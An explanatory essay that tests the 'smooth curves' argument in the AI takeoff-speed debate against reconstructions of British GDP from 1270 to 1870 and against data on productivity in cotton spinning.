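# Do British GDP and the history of technology show smooth growth? The historical evidence for continuity and its limits

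## The argument from smooth curves and the terms it uses

Researchers who study the future of artificial intelligence disagree about how abruptly it would transform the world, a question they call takeoff speed. Some expect AI to build up over years or decades, with each system improving modestly on the last. Others expect it to go quickly from mattering little to mattering more than anything else. Those who expect gradual change have long appealed to economic history. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson argued that an AI revolution would resemble the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions, in which inventions built on one another over decades or centuries and nobody could point to the day industrialization happened. His opponent, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, expected the whole change to take between a few hours and a few years.

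Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) gives the shortest version of the historical argument. This blog essay covers a later round of the same dispute, in which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano had taken over Hanson's side. Alexander introduces a chart of British GDP (the value of all the goods and services the country produces in a year) with the words "this is how everything always works". He comments, "Industrial Revolution? What Industrial Revolution?" and describes the line as "just a nice smooth exponential curve". He makes a weaker claim about individual technologies, that they "usually" follow smooth curves too, citing as examples Nintil, José Luis Ricón's website, and the work of Katja Grace, whose group AI Impacts surveyed 38 technology trends in search of exceptions.

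### Christiano's doubling test

*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) presents the argument that these curves are supposed to support. Its first premise is that a slightly worse version of a thing is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will probably build the worse version first. Its second premise is that a slightly worse version of a world-changing AI would also change the world, producing almost as much economic growth and military power as the better version would. If both premises hold, somewhat less extreme AI will have already transformed the world by the time the most extreme AI arrives.

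The second premise is more open to objection than the first. Precursors can exist for years without having much effect. In Alexander's summary, Yudkowsky sees the Wright brothers this way, because they built the first aircraft that could fly at all rather than enlarging one that flew badly. Christiano also has to explain why humans came to dominate the planet and chimpanzees, with rather similar brains, did not. His answer is that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for making technology or doing science, so a large improvement in those abilities could be within easy reach and go unused. Companies building AI will aim directly at usefulness, and they would already have made any trivial change that made a product ten times better. This answer limits the relevant historical evidence to curves for things that people were trying hard to improve.

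Christiano stated the disagreement in terms of world output to make it testable. He expects output to double over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. He calls takeoff slow if this happens and fast if it does not. World output now doubles roughly every 25 years, growing a little under 3 per cent a year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, and doubling in one year requires 100 per cent. Even a slow takeoff would therefore include growth more than six times as fast as today's.

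Without the word "complete", nearly every path would count as a slow takeoff, because any year in which a growing economy doubles sits inside some four-year stretch in which it also at least doubles. Suppose output grows by 10, 18, 25 and 35 per cent in four successive years and then by 100 per cent. Output has already multiplied by 2.19 before the last year begins, so the takeoff counts as slow. If growth is instead 3 per cent in each of those four years and then 100 per cent, output has risen only 13 per cent beforehand, and the takeoff counts as fast.

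Christiano is not close to certain of his own view. In a later comment he gave about a 30 per cent chance to a one-year doubling with no four-year doubling before it, and perhaps 10 to 20 per cent to the more extreme world Yudkowsky has in mind. When Alexander wrote, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave Christiano's version a 69 per cent chance.

A slow takeoff would give people years of visible warning to test weaker systems and involve governments, though many competing companies and states would be shaping the result at once. With a fast takeoff, there would be almost no warning, and researchers would need to have their safety methods ready before they could try them on the systems they were meant for.

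### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

A quantity grows exponentially when it gains the same percentage every year. If it starts at $Y_0$ and grows at a rate $g$ (0.01 for 1 per cent), then after $t$ years it stands at

$$Y(t) = Y_0\,e^{gt}.$$

Its doubling time, the number of years it takes to double, is constant at $\ln 2 / g$, or about $0.69/g$. That is about 70 years at 1 per cent growth a year and nearly 350 years at 0.2 per cent.

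Taking logarithms of both sides gives $\ln Y = \ln Y_0 + gt$, a straight line with slope $g$. This is why economists like to plot long series on a logarithmic axis, where equal distances represent equal multiples, so the step from 100 to 200 is as tall as the step from 1,000 to 2,000. Constant percentage growth then appears as a straight line, faster growth as a steeper line, and a change in the growth rate as a bend.

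Hyperbolic growth is growth whose percentage rate itself rises with the level. In general form,

$$\frac{dY}{dt} = a\,Y^{1+b}, \qquad b > 0,$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants. (Setting $b$ to zero gives back the exponential case.) The simplest version has $b = 1$, so that doubling the level doubles the growth rate, and its solution is

$$Y(t) = \frac{Y_0}{1 - g_0 t},$$

with $g_0$ the growth rate at the start. The denominator reaches zero when $t = 1/g_0$, and there the curve goes to infinity. An economy that begins at 1 per cent a year on this curve doubles in 50 years, doubles again in 25, then in 12.5, and has run through infinitely many doublings by year 100. No real economy could do that, so the formula has to fail at some point before the date it gives. On a logarithmic axis the curve bends upward the whole way, with no corner anywhere.

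Christiano's forecast belongs to this second family. In a passage that Alexander quotes, he describes AI as "just another, faster step in the hyperbolic growth we are currently experiencing", meaning a further rise in the growth rate without a break. The simple curve above passes his doubling test, because it completes a four-year doubling between eight and four years before its end date and begins its first one-year doubling only two years before that date. So an economy could accelerate towards infinity within a century and still count as a slow takeoff.

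### One invented series, drawn three ways

These shapes are easy to misjudge by eye, as an invented example shows. An economy's output starts at 100 and grows for 400 years. In the steady version, it grows at 1 per cent a year throughout. In the leap version, it also grows at 1 per cent, but doubles overnight in year 200. In the bend version, it grows at 0.2 per cent for the first 200 years and at 1 per cent after that.

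| Year | Steady | Leap | Bend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 | 270 | 270 | 122 |
| 200 | 732 | 732, then 1,463 | 149 |
| 300 | 1,979 | 3,958 | 403 |
| 400 | 5,352 | 10,705 | 1,091 |

The three versions are easy to tell apart on a logarithmic axis. The steady version is a straight line. The leap version is two parallel lines with a vertical step between them. The bend version is an unbroken line with a corner in year 200, after which it climbs five times as steeply.

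An ordinary axis, where equal distances stand for equal amounts, is much less helpful. When the steady and bend versions are each scaled to fill their own chart, both reach about 14 per cent of the chart's height in year 200 and follow the same curve from there, because both then grow at 1 per cent. They differ only before year 200, when the steady line rises from 2 per cent of the height and the bend line from 9 per cent. Both lines look like a long flat stretch followed by a surge, although the growth rate changed only in the bend version.

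The surge in the steady version also has no fixed date. If its chart ends in year 300 instead of year 400, the apparent take-off moves back by a century. *How Sharp a Turn Did Humans Take in the Industrial Revolution?* (2017), a blog post about charts of human progress, makes this point about relative progress: "one man's flat line is another man's explosion".

Ordinary axes can hide leaps too. The overnight doubling in year 200 takes up about 7 per cent of the height of its chart, which a reader would notice. If the same doubling happened in year 50, it would take up 1.5 per cent, roughly the thickness of a heavy line.

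The leap version is also the only one of the three that contains a jump, or discontinuity, meaning progress that arrives at once and long before the earlier trend would have reached it. AI Impacts measures a jump by how many years the same progress would have taken at the past rate. The overnight doubling is a 70-year jump, since the economy would have needed 70 years to double at 1 per cent a year.

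### What "continuous" can mean

When people call history continuous, they tend to conflate the claim that the level of output never jumps with the claim that its growth rate never changes. The bend version of the invented series fits the first claim, since its output each year is within about 1 per cent of the previous year's, but not the second, since its growth rate changes.

Alexander's phrase commits him to the stronger claim, because an exponential curve has a constant growth rate. Christiano needs only the weaker claim, and the stronger one would count against his prediction that growth will rise from 3 per cent a year to something like 19 and then to 100. If the Industrial Revolution had not changed the growth rate of British output, it would be a precedent for an AI revolution that doesn't change growth either, and would support neither side of the takeoff debate. Christiano's view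 would gain support from a history in which growth sped up, perhaps a great deal, but passed through the intermediate rates on the way.

A third claim is sometimes made alongside these two, that there was no great change in how people lived. GDP is a weak guide to this, because the growth rate of total output is roughly the growth rate of population plus the growth rate of GDP per head (total output divided by population). Suppose a country's population grows at 1 per cent a year while output per head stays constant. If population growth then stops and output per head starts rising at 1 per cent a year, total GDP continues along the same straight line on a logarithmic axis. But the standard of living, which had not changed for generations, now doubles within a lifetime.

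Evidence on living conditions can therefore point the other way from a smooth GDP chart without contradicting it. *Everything was awful for a very long time* (2021) plots six measures over the past few millennia as a picture of human welfare, and reports a sharp rise around 1800 to 1870 that remains on a logarithmic scale. Its author calls this a jump. A rise spread over seventy years is nearer to a change of growth rate, and the essay itself treats the usual explanation, that the Industrial Revolution was the main cause, as debatable. Still, anyone who read "What Industrial Revolution?" as a statement about how people lived would have to explain it away. (Yudkowsky has a related complaint about technology, that progress may look gradual only on a metric chosen afterwards.)

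Alexander doesn't say in his text which data series the chart uses or what kind of axis it has. The data may come from the Bank of England's collection of long-run statistics, which Our World in Data's *Gross domestic product (GDP) in England* (2026) plots from 1270 onward, but nothing in the essay's wording confirms this. His word "curve" weakly suggests a linear axis, since exponential growth is a straight line on a logarithmic axis, but people often call those straight lines exponential curves too.

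A straight line on a logarithmic axis would be real evidence that total output grew at a constant rate. A smooth upward curve on an ordinary axis would be evidence of very little, because an economy that grew at 0.2 per cent a year for centuries and then at 1 per cent produces nearly the same curve as one that grew at a constant rate. Telling these two histories apart requires growth rates for each period, both for total output and for output per head.

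## British GDP from 1270 to 1870

Nobody measured GDP in medieval England, so historians have reconstructed it from farm accounts, customs records and inventories of farmers' belongings made after their deaths. Stephen Broadberry, Bruce Campbell, Alexander Klein, Mark Overton and Bas van Leeuwen made the annual series that later tests of British growth start from. They presented preliminary estimates in a 2010 working paper, *British Economic Growth, 1270-1870*, and published the finished series in a 2015 book of the same title.

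The team calculated GDP by combining estimates of output in farming, industry and services, instead of adding up wages, rents and profits. The choice matters because a rival series based on incomes has a different shape.

### How the team built the series

To estimate crop output, the team multiplied the acres sown by the yield per acre, then subtracted the grain that farmers kept for seed or fed to working animals. The yields come from three sets of records. The accounts of medieval estates cover the same farms over many years, but they dwindle in the fifteenth century. Probate inventories, available from about 1550, list what a farmer owned at death and allow an indirect estimate of yields from the value of the crops. Farmers' own accounts are available from the early eighteenth century. Because the farms in the records change from year to year, the team used a regression with a separate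 term for each farm and each year. Without it, a year whose surviving records came from fertile farms would look like a good harvest.

Estimating the output of animal products took more guesswork. The team multiplied the number of animals by the share that produced milk, meat or wool, and then by the yield per animal. They call these estimates "necessarily provisional".

Only a few industrial trades have their own output figures before 1700. Tin has nearly complete annual figures from 1301, and bar iron from 1490. The team estimated cloth output from wool production minus wool exports, leather output from hides, and printing output from the number of new English book titles. They assumed that food processing grew with farm output and that building grew with population, with allowances for towns and medieval churches. For services, they measured government by its revenue and trade partly by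 shipping, and they assumed that housing and domestic service grew with population.

The team combined the sectors by weighting each one by its share of GDP in a benchmark year, and changed the weights several times. Farming counts for 42 per cent of output in the weights for 1381, 28 per cent in those for 1700 and 22 per cent in those for 1841. GDP per head also depends on the population figures, which parish registers make fairly firm from 1541. The earlier figures are more speculative. The team puts the medieval peak at 4.81 million people in 1348, but some historians have argued for at least 6 million, which would make medieval people poorer and later growth per head faster. The team objects that English farms could hardly have fed so many.

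The series covers England up to 1700 and Great Britain after that. Crafts and Mills (2016), in *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth*, quote the book's figures for both territories in 1700: 5.2 million people producing £12.68 each in England, and 6.2 million producing £12.24 each in Great Britain. Switching from England to Great Britain therefore raises total output by about 15 per cent and lowers output per head by 3 or 4 per cent, with no change in actual production. The team avoids this false jump by setting both territories to 100 in 1700 and joining the two indexes there. They had less evidence on farming outside England, and assumed that British agriculture as a whole followed the English trend.

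Farm output is hardest to estimate between the end of the estate accounts and the start of the inventories. Broadberry and colleagues date this "statistical Dark Age" to 1493–1553. They estimated how much food people bought at given prices and incomes in 1301–1492 and 1553–1700, then used the same relationship to predict farm output in the missing years, for which prices and wages survive.

### Smoothness that comes from the method

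Some of these steps build smooth growth into the data. For years with no shipping figures, the team used log-linear interpolation, which assumes constant percentage growth between two known points.

Milk yield per cow is a clearer example, rising by 16.4 per cent in every half-century from the 1550s to the 1850s in the 2010 figures. Beef per animal rises by 14.3 per cent each half-century. Real herds would not have improved so evenly. The rates are constant because the figures between benchmark dates are interpolated, even across the Industrial Revolution. But dairy products and beef made up only about an eighth of farm output in the 1750s, and farming about a quarter of GDP, so this regularity has little effect on total GDP.

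The assumptions about population have a larger effect. The estimates before 1700 assume that housing and domestic service grew exactly as fast as population. These made up 47 per cent of the service sector around 1700, and services made up 34 per cent of GDP, so the assumption rules out growth per head and jumps in roughly a sixth of the economy.

The change in farm records has visibly affected the series. In *British business cycles, 1270–1870*, Broadberry, Campbell and colleagues (2025) measured how far GDP typically deviated from its trend under each kind of evidence. They date the interpolated period to 1451–1550, which is somewhat longer than the gap given in the book.

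| Years | Main evidence for farming | Average distance of GDP from trend |
|---|---|---|
| 1271–1450 | Estate accounts | 4.0 per cent |
| 1451–1550 | Prediction from prices and wages | 2.2 per cent |
| 1551–1720 | Probate inventories | 5.7 per cent |
| 1721–1870 | Farmers' accounts | 1.9 per cent |

The calm between 1451 and 1551 is a product of the interpolation, since the English economy is unlikely to have become twice as steady in 1451 and then much more erratic a century later. Some of the turbulence after 1551 comes from small samples, because a single year often has fewer than ten usable inventories. The team corrected the series by rescaling the fluctuations in each period to match the changing volatility of farm prices. After the correction, the average distance from trend is close to 2.5 per cent in the first three periods and 1.9 per cent in the last. The correction changes only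 the short-run swings, so trend growth in the 2025 article is the same as in the 2015 book.

Interpolation could hide a sudden rise that reversed itself within a gap in the data. It could also make a lasting jump look like gradual growth over several decades. But it can't explain why output grew so much faster in the nineteenth century than in the fourteenth, because both centuries have direct evidence. The acceleration after 1780 rests on the best data in the series. The earlier acceleration in the late seventeenth century should be treated with more caution because it falls in the period of the inventories.

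Averaging smooths the curve further. Before 1700, output often swung by as much as 5 per cent either side of its trend, in cycles of three or four years. If growth rose from 0.2 to 0.48 per cent a year, the extra growth would take nearly twenty years to add up to 5 per cent. The long-run curve looks smooth mainly because these swings disappear at the scale of centuries.

### Growth rates for each period

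Broadberry and colleagues found in 2010 that English GDP per head grew by 0.20 per cent a year between 1270 and 1700, and British GDP per head by 0.48 per cent a year between 1700 and 1870. Income per head doubles in about 347 years at the first rate and about 144 years at the second. Their 2015 book gives a similar rate for the earlier period, about 0.18 per cent a year, with GDP per head rising from £6.07 in the early fourteenth century to £12.68 in 1700, in constant prices.

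Total output, which is what Alexander's chart shows, accelerated much more. It grew by 0.24 per cent a year before 1700 and 1.31 per cent a year afterwards, so its doubling time fell from about 290 years to 53. The 2010 paper also gives rates for shorter periods, calculated between ten-year averages where the records allow:

| Period | Total GDP, per cent a year | GDP per head, per cent a year |
|---|---|---|
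| 1270s to 1300s | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| 1300s to 1340s | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| 1340s to 1400s | −0.60 | 0.73 |
| 1400s to 1450s | −0.04 | 0.10 |
| 1450s to 1480s | −0.15 | −0.44 |
| 1480s to 1550s | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| 1550s to 1600s | 0.79 | 0.12 |
| 1600s to 1650s | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 1650s to 1690s | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 1700s to 1760s | 0.52 | 0.21 |
| 1760s to 1780s | 0.89 | 0.20 |
| 1780s to 1800s | 1.66 | 0.56 |
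| 1800s to 1830s | 1.86 | 0.42 |
| 1830s to 1860s | 2.40 | 1.20 |

No single exponential fits total GDP over the whole period. Constant growth from the 1270s to the 1860s would have been about half a per cent a year, and would have put output in 1700 at roughly three and a half times its estimated level. Estimated GDP falls far below this constant-growth path, then climbs steeply to meet it. The gap is clear on a logarithmic axis but nearly invisible on an ordinary one.

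Growth accelerated gradually after 1760, rising from 0.52 per cent to 0.89, 1.66, 1.86 and then 2.40 per cent. The level of British output never jumped, so it was continuous even though its growth rate was not.

Income per head grew by around half a per cent a year at most during the decades that textbooks call the Industrial Revolution, from about 1760 to 1830. Population growth rose from 0.68 per cent a year in the 1760s and 1770s to 1.44 per cent in the first three decades of the nineteenth century, and took up most of the extra output. Decades of sustained growth above 1 per cent a year in income per head began only after 1830. Someone dating the Industrial Revolution by total output would therefore put it around 1780, but might put it fifty years later if they used income per head.

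### Christiano's test on British output

Christiano's criterion is that output should complete a four-year doubling before it begins a one-year doubling. Britain's economy grew too slowly for these periods, so they have to be lengthened. One way is to find the fastest doubling in the record and check whether, before it began, output had already doubled over a period four times as long.

Compounding the rates in the table gives three successive doublings of British output. The first took about 95 years and ended in the mid-1790s, the second took about 40 and ended in the mid-1830s, and the third took about 30 and ended in the mid-1860s. Both earlier doublings took less than 120 years, which is four times the length of the third, so by this version of the test Britain's industrialization was a slow takeoff.

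But Britain was almost certain to meet this criterion, because doubling in 120 years takes growth of only 0.58 per cent a year, and total output had been growing at about that rate since the late fifteenth century. Britain would have met it even if growth had jumped straight from 0.6 to 2.4 per cent. The criterion is a stricter test for AI because a one-year doubling is about 25 times as fast as the world economy's present growth, whereas British growth rose less than fivefold between the early eighteenth century and the mid-nineteenth.

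A stricter version of the test would use a factor of two instead of four. Britain fails this version, because the 40-year doubling that began in the 1790s followed a doubling that took about 95 years, and the limit would be 80. Growth did pass through intermediate rates, but it did so within a few decades, and whether Britain counts as gradual depends on how fine a gradation the test requires.

### Why estimates of growth in 1760–1830 fell

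Historians used to think that growth had accelerated more sharply. The standard figures came from *British Economic Growth, 1688–1959*, which Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole published in the 1960s. Nicholas Crafts and C. Knick Harley revised them downwards in the 1980s, at first independently, and restated their joint view in 1992. *British Economic Growth and the Business Cycle, 1700-1870* (Broadberry, Campbell and colleagues, 2011) explains the errors in the earlier estimates for each sector.

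The industrial problem came from an index that Walther Hoffmann published in 1955. Hoffmann had data for trades that made up only 56 per cent of industry, and he scaled up their weights to represent the whole. His sample included cotton and iron, which were growing far faster than everything else, and the scaling nearly doubled their weight. For example, if fast-growing trades make up 20 per cent of industry and grow by 5 per cent a year, while the rest grows by 1 per cent, industry as a whole grows by 1.8 per cent. If the sample covers 56 per cent of industry and includes all the fast-growing trades, scaling up raises their weight to 36 per cent and estimated growth to 2.4 per cent. Harley and Crafts kept cotton and iron at their true weights and scaled up only the other trades.

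For services, Deane and Cole had adjusted early nineteenth-century money incomes with a general price index. Crafts showed that this made commerce grow implausibly fast. For agriculture, they had assumed that corn consumption per person stayed constant throughout the period. Crafts thought this indefensible because incomes were rising and the relative price of corn was changing, so he estimated how demand would have responded to both.

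Annual growth of total GDP in the Crafts–Harley estimates compares with the 2010 series as follows:

| Period | Crafts and Harley, per cent | Broadberry and colleagues, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 1700–1760 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| 1760–1780 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| 1780–1801 | 1.38 | 1.54 |
| 1801–1830 | 1.90 | 1.69 |

The two columns are close, but they are not independent, because the newer series adopts the corrected industrial weights and many of the same industrial data. The two series use different sources for farming and date its slowdown differently. Crafts and Harley estimate that agriculture grew by only 0.13 per cent a year between 1760 and 1780, while Broadberry and colleagues estimate 0.83 per cent and place the slowdown in the early nineteenth century. As a result, the newer series accelerates a little earlier and more evenly.

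If output grew more slowly between 1760 and 1830 than historians had thought, as these revisions suggest, Britain must have been richer in 1760 than they had thought, and more of its growth must have come earlier. But even in the Crafts–Harley figures, the growth rate of total output nearly tripled between the 1760s and the 1820s, so growth still accelerated.

### Crafts and Mills look for breaks in the trend

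Crafts and Mills extended the series from the 2015 book to 1913, using estimates for the United Kingdom, and tested statistically when its growth rate had changed. They first used a Hodrick–Prescott filter, a standard method for fitting a flexible trend to uneven data. Estimated trend growth in GDP per head stayed near zero until the late seventeenth century and peaked at about 1.25 per cent a year in the mid-nineteenth. But the margins of error were so wide that no difference between periods was statistically significant, and zero trend growth could not be ruled out even after the Industrial Revolution.

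Their preferred model is a chain of straight lines on a logarithmic axis. If $x_t$ is the logarithm of GDP per head in year $t$, then

$$x_t = \mu + \beta t + \sum_i \delta_i\,\max(0,\; t - T_i) + u_t.$$

Growth starts at $\beta$ and changes by $\delta_i$ at each break date $T_i$, while $u_t$ is the fluctuation around the trend. Because each break term is zero at its own break date, the trend line can bend there but can't jump. The method is therefore used to detect changes in the growth rate. It can approximate a jump only with two bends close together and a very steep line between them.

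They found these annual growth rates, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets:

| Series | Period | Growth, per cent a year |
|---|---|---|
| GDP per head | Before 1663, apart from the Black Death | 0.03 (0.00 to 0.06) |
| GDP per head | 1663–1707 | 0.84 (0.68 to 1.00) |
| GDP per head | 1707–1822 | 0.27 (0.21 to 0.33) |
| GDP per head | 1822–1913 | 1.03 (0.97 to 1.09) |
| Total GDP | 1476–1781 | 0.60 (0.56 to 0.64) |
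| Total GDP | 1781–1913 | 2.04 (2.00 to 2.08) |

These narrow intervals assume that the break dates are known. Crafts and Mills chose the dates for GDP per head by eye, starting from the narrative in the book, because the automatic methods did not suit this kind of model. David Greasley and two co-authors had earlier fitted two breaks to a series running to 2011 and put them at 1582 and 1853. It is therefore much more certain that growth accelerated than when it did. The 1707 break needs extra care because it falls between the change of territory in 1700 and the change of farm records around 1720, either of which might have contributed to the apparent slowdown.

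The Black Death appears as a steep segment between 1348 and 1352. Plague killed nearly half the population, leaving the survivors with more land and livestock each. Total output fell by 27 per cent, output per head rose by 36 per cent, and neither change soon reversed. At the earlier growth rate of 0.03 per cent a year, output per head would have taken about a thousand years to rise that much. The rise was not a technological breakthrough, but it counts as an enormous jump in GDP per head by the measure that AI Impacts uses, mainly because earlier growth was so close to zero.

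The average growth rate of 0.20 per cent a year for 1270–1700, which implies a doubling time of 347 years, is correct but describes hardly any actual period. In the fitted model, the Black Death multiplies GDP per head by 1.36, and the spurt from 1663 to 1700 multiplies it by about 1.36 again. Together they account for nearly all of the doubling, and trend growth was close to zero for most of those four centuries.

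Straight segments also exaggerate how abruptly growth changed in 1781, because they cannot represent growth that rises over several decades. Crafts and Mills therefore tried a curved trend for total GDP after that date, and it fitted better. Their equation still implies that growth jumped in 1781, from about 0.6 per cent to between 1.3 and 1.4 per cent, and then rose gradually to a maximum of 2.27 per cent in 1857 before falling. A curved trend did not improve the fit for GDP per head after 1822.

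Crafts and Mills also tested how long the effects of a shock lasted. Some economists had proposed that the Industrial Revolution was a special era in which each boom or slump in industrial output permanently changed its level. If so, growth would have accumulated from many small, lasting steps. The data supported this idea when Crafts and Mills fitted a straight trend to industrial output between 1782 and 1851, but not when they allowed the trend to curve, because output then returned to the trend after each shock. They concluded that the period was distinctive for its high trend rate of growth, which was much higher than before and somewhat higher than after.

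### Dating growth from wages and population

Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, estimated productivity without measuring output. Productivity here means how much the economy could produce from given amounts of land, labour and capital. They used long records of real wages and population, which they consider among the best available.

Their reasoning starts from the fact that land was limited. When there are more workers on the same land, each additional worker adds less, and wages fall. In the simplest version of the model,

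$$W_t = (1-\alpha)\,A_t\left(\frac{Z}{L_t}\right)^{\alpha},$$

where $W_t$ is the real wage, $A_t$ is productivity, $Z$ is the fixed amount of land, $L_t$ is the number of workers and $\alpha$ measures how important land is in production. If $\alpha$ were one half, for example, halving the population would raise wages by 41 per cent without any improvement in technology. Once $\alpha$ is known, wages and population together determine $A_t$.

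A plot of wages against population suggests that productivity in England grew little between 1300 and 1630. Wages rose between 1300 and 1450, when plague halved the population, then fell as the population recovered between 1450 and 1600. By 1630, both wages and population were nearly back to their 1300 levels. If productivity had grown, the same number of people would have earned more. During the seventeenth century, wages began to rise above their earlier level for a given population.

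To estimate $\alpha$, the three economists used the Black Death as a natural experiment, then checked the estimate with a full model in which population also responds to wages. In the 2024 revision of the paper, productivity growth is zero until 1600, about 2 per cent a decade from 1600 to 1800, and about 5 per cent a decade from 1810 to 1860. This is consistent with a rise in GDP per head during the fourteenth century, because the fall in population moved the economy along the old curve without shifting it.

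Revisions to *When Did Growth Begin?* have kept 1600 as the start of growth but changed the size of the later acceleration. The March 2021 abstract, quoted in a post of the same title on the economics blog Marginal Revolution (2021), gives growth of 4 per cent a decade from 1600 to 1810, followed by a "rapid acceleration". Another version's abstract gives 3 per cent a decade from 1600 to 1760 and 6 per cent from 1770 to 1860. The final article in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2025) also has growth beginning in 1600, at 2 per cent a decade.

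How sharply productivity growth rose during the Industrial Revolution depends largely on how one treats coal. Steam power could supply energy without woods for fuel or fields for fodder. Bouscasse and his co-authors therefore let the importance of land in production fall after 1760 and used land rents to estimate how quickly. Rents rose only modestly while labour and capital grew enormously, which suggests that land's importance fell fast. With this adjustment, the change in how the economy used land accounts for much of the extra output of the Industrial Revolution, and productivity growth rises only moderately. If they hold the importance of land fixed, they find a much larger break in productivity growth in 1810. A reader who counts the reduced dependence on land as technical progress may reasonably prefer that estimate.

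The method assumes that employers paid workers the value of what they added, which the three economists themselves call a strong assumption for pre-industrial England. In its basic form, it also treats the amount of labour as proportional to population, so a change in the number of days people worked could be mistaken for a change in productivity.

### Gregory Clark's income series

The economic historian Gregory Clark built his series from the income side, using wages, land rents and returns on capital, and it shows much less growth before industrialization. As Crafts and Mills summarise it, incomes at the time of the Industrial Revolution were no higher than 400 years earlier. Clark also estimates that England was no more productive in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth. Bouscasse and colleagues, by contrast, estimate that productivity rose by 96 per cent between 1500 and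 1850.

One reason for the disagreement is that wage records usually give daily pay, while GDP measures annual output. Broadberry and colleagues argue that fifteenth-century workers used their high daily pay to take more time off, and that from the sixteenth century people had to work harder to keep up their incomes as daily pay fell. If so, daily wages overstate fifteenth-century prosperity and miss some of the later growth in annual income. Output per person could then have been higher in 1700 than in 1450 without a matching rise in daily wages. This explanation is plausible but not decisive, because how hard people worked is difficult to measure.

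Days worked can't be the whole explanation, because Bouscasse and his co-authors use Clark's wages for building workers and still find growth after 1600. They infer productivity from wages and population, while Clark takes a weighted average of real wages, rents and returns on capital. After a plague, wages should rise and rents should fall, leaving productivity unchanged. If the rent series falls too little, the fifteenth century will look too productive and later centuries will seem to show no progress. Clark has since replaced his early rent series and corrected an error in the 2010 estimates. He has also said that the swings before 1600, unless they are measurement error, imply "quite inexplicable fluctuations" in the economy's performance.

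Other evidence supports some growth before 1700. Broadberry and colleagues cite probate records from five counties in which the median value of the goods people left at death nearly doubled between 1550 and 1750. The share of English people living in towns of at least 10,000 rose from 4 per cent in 1300 to 13 per cent in 1700, and feeding so many townspeople requires productive farms. In Robert Allen's estimates, which Bouscasse and co-authors set against Clark's, agricultural productivity was 162 per cent higher in 1850 than in 1500. None of these measures covers the whole economy, but they would be hard to explain if nothing had improved in four centuries.

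The Industrial Revolution looks most like a sharp break in Clark's series, where lasting growth in the nineteenth century follows centuries with no net gain. But even Clark dates the start of slow growth in income per head to around 1600, which makes the break less abrupt. The output series spreads the change over a longer time. Growth spurts after 1660, slows in the eighteenth century, and then accelerates again, from about 1780 in total output and from the 1820s in income per head.

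## Cotton spinning and steam power during the Industrial Revolution

Total British output never jumped during the Industrial Revolution, even though cotton spinning moved from spinning wheels in cottages to factories and steam engines began to drive machinery in the same decades. GDP adds up the output of every industry, so a small industry has little effect on the total even when it grows quickly.

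If industry $i$ produces $Y_i$ and the whole economy produces $Y$, then

$$\frac{\Delta Y}{Y} = \sum_i \frac{Y_i}{Y}\cdot\frac{\Delta Y_i}{Y_i} = \sum_i s_i\,g_i,$$

where $s_i$ is the industry's share of output and $g_i$ its growth rate. Each industry adds its share times its growth. An industry that makes up 2 per cent of output and grows by 8 per cent a year adds 0.16 percentage points to national growth. Even if it doubled its output in a single year it would add only 2 points, which is less than the ordinary ups and downs of English output before 1700.

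If the industry keeps growing, its share of output rises, and so does its contribution to growth. With the rest of the economy growing at 1 per cent, the invented industry would reach about 13 per cent of output after thirty years and add a full percentage point to growth. Total growth would speed up gradually. But this calculation assumes steady prices, and the price of cotton goods fell steeply as output rose, which held back the industry's share.

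*Simulating the Two Views of the British Industrial Revolution* (Harley and Crafts, 2000) puts cotton output in 1841 at 125 times its 1770 level, which is growth of about 7 per cent a year. It puts sales of cotton goods in 1841 at 10.3 per cent of national income. Nearly half of that paid for raw cotton and other materials, so the industry's own share was about 5.4 per cent. With that share, cotton growing at its average rate would have added 0.38 percentage points a year to national growth. In 1770 its share was between 1 and 2 per cent at the prices of the time, and the same growth rate would have added about 0.1 points.

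The cotton industry grew 125-fold but raised the growth rate of national output by perhaps 0.3 percentage points over seventy years. That was roughly a fifth of the total rise of about 1.5 points between the 1770s and the mid-nineteenth century.

### How fast spinning improved

Before the 1760s, British spinners made cotton yarn on a hand-turned wheel that twisted one thread at a time. Baines, in *Edward Baines on the Mechanization of Spinning* (1835), called this "an extremely slow mode of spinning" that could not keep pace with the weavers, even with thousands of wheels turning from morning till night. Three machines replaced the wheel: James Hargreaves's spinning jenny in the mid-1760s, Richard Arkwright's water-frame a few years later, and Samuel Crompton's mule in about 1779. All three worked many spindles at once, and the mule could also spin much finer thread. (Eli Whitney's cotton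 gin, another famous invention of the period, cleaned raw cotton before it reached the spinner.)

The best-known estimates of the labour saved are Harold Catling's, for a pound of very fine yarn. Maw, Solar and colleagues (2022), in *After the great inventions*, think these estimates are misleading and offer their own estimates of a worker's daily output. The last column below converts their figures into hours per pound of medium yarn, assuming the twelve-hour day that Catling's figures imply.

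| Method | Hours per pound, very fine yarn (Catling) | Hours per pound, medium yarn (from Maw and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | 500 | at least 60 |
| Crompton's first mule, about 1779 | under 24 | 12 |
| Hand-powered mule, 1790s | – | 3.4 |
| Power-assisted mule, 1825 to early 1830s | a little over 1 | 0.6 |

In Catling's column, the first mule removes more than 95 per cent of the labour, and fast progress follows. The apparent jump is measured against Indian hand spinners, because nobody in Britain spun yarn that fine before the mule. The 60 hours in the other column is also partly hypothetical, because it assumes that a hand spinner could have made as many yards of medium yarn in a day as of the coarse yarn that British spinners actually produced.

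The jenny can be compared more directly with the spinning wheel, since it made much the same yarn and also needed only one worker. Maw and colleagues measure output in hanks, lengths of 840 yards. A hand spinner made about 8 hanks a day and a worker on a 16-spindle jenny about 26, a little over three times as many. Robert Allen had reached a similar figure from what spinners earned per piece.

Older accounts give much larger gains because they count spindles. *Technological Transformations and Long Waves* (Ayres, 1989) states that a single operator's productivity rose a hundredfold in one generation and a thousandfold in two. But each spindle on the early machines produced at most 2 hanks a day, a quarter of the output of a spinning wheel. Threads broke more often on the machines than in a spinner's hands, and the worker had to stop and mend them.

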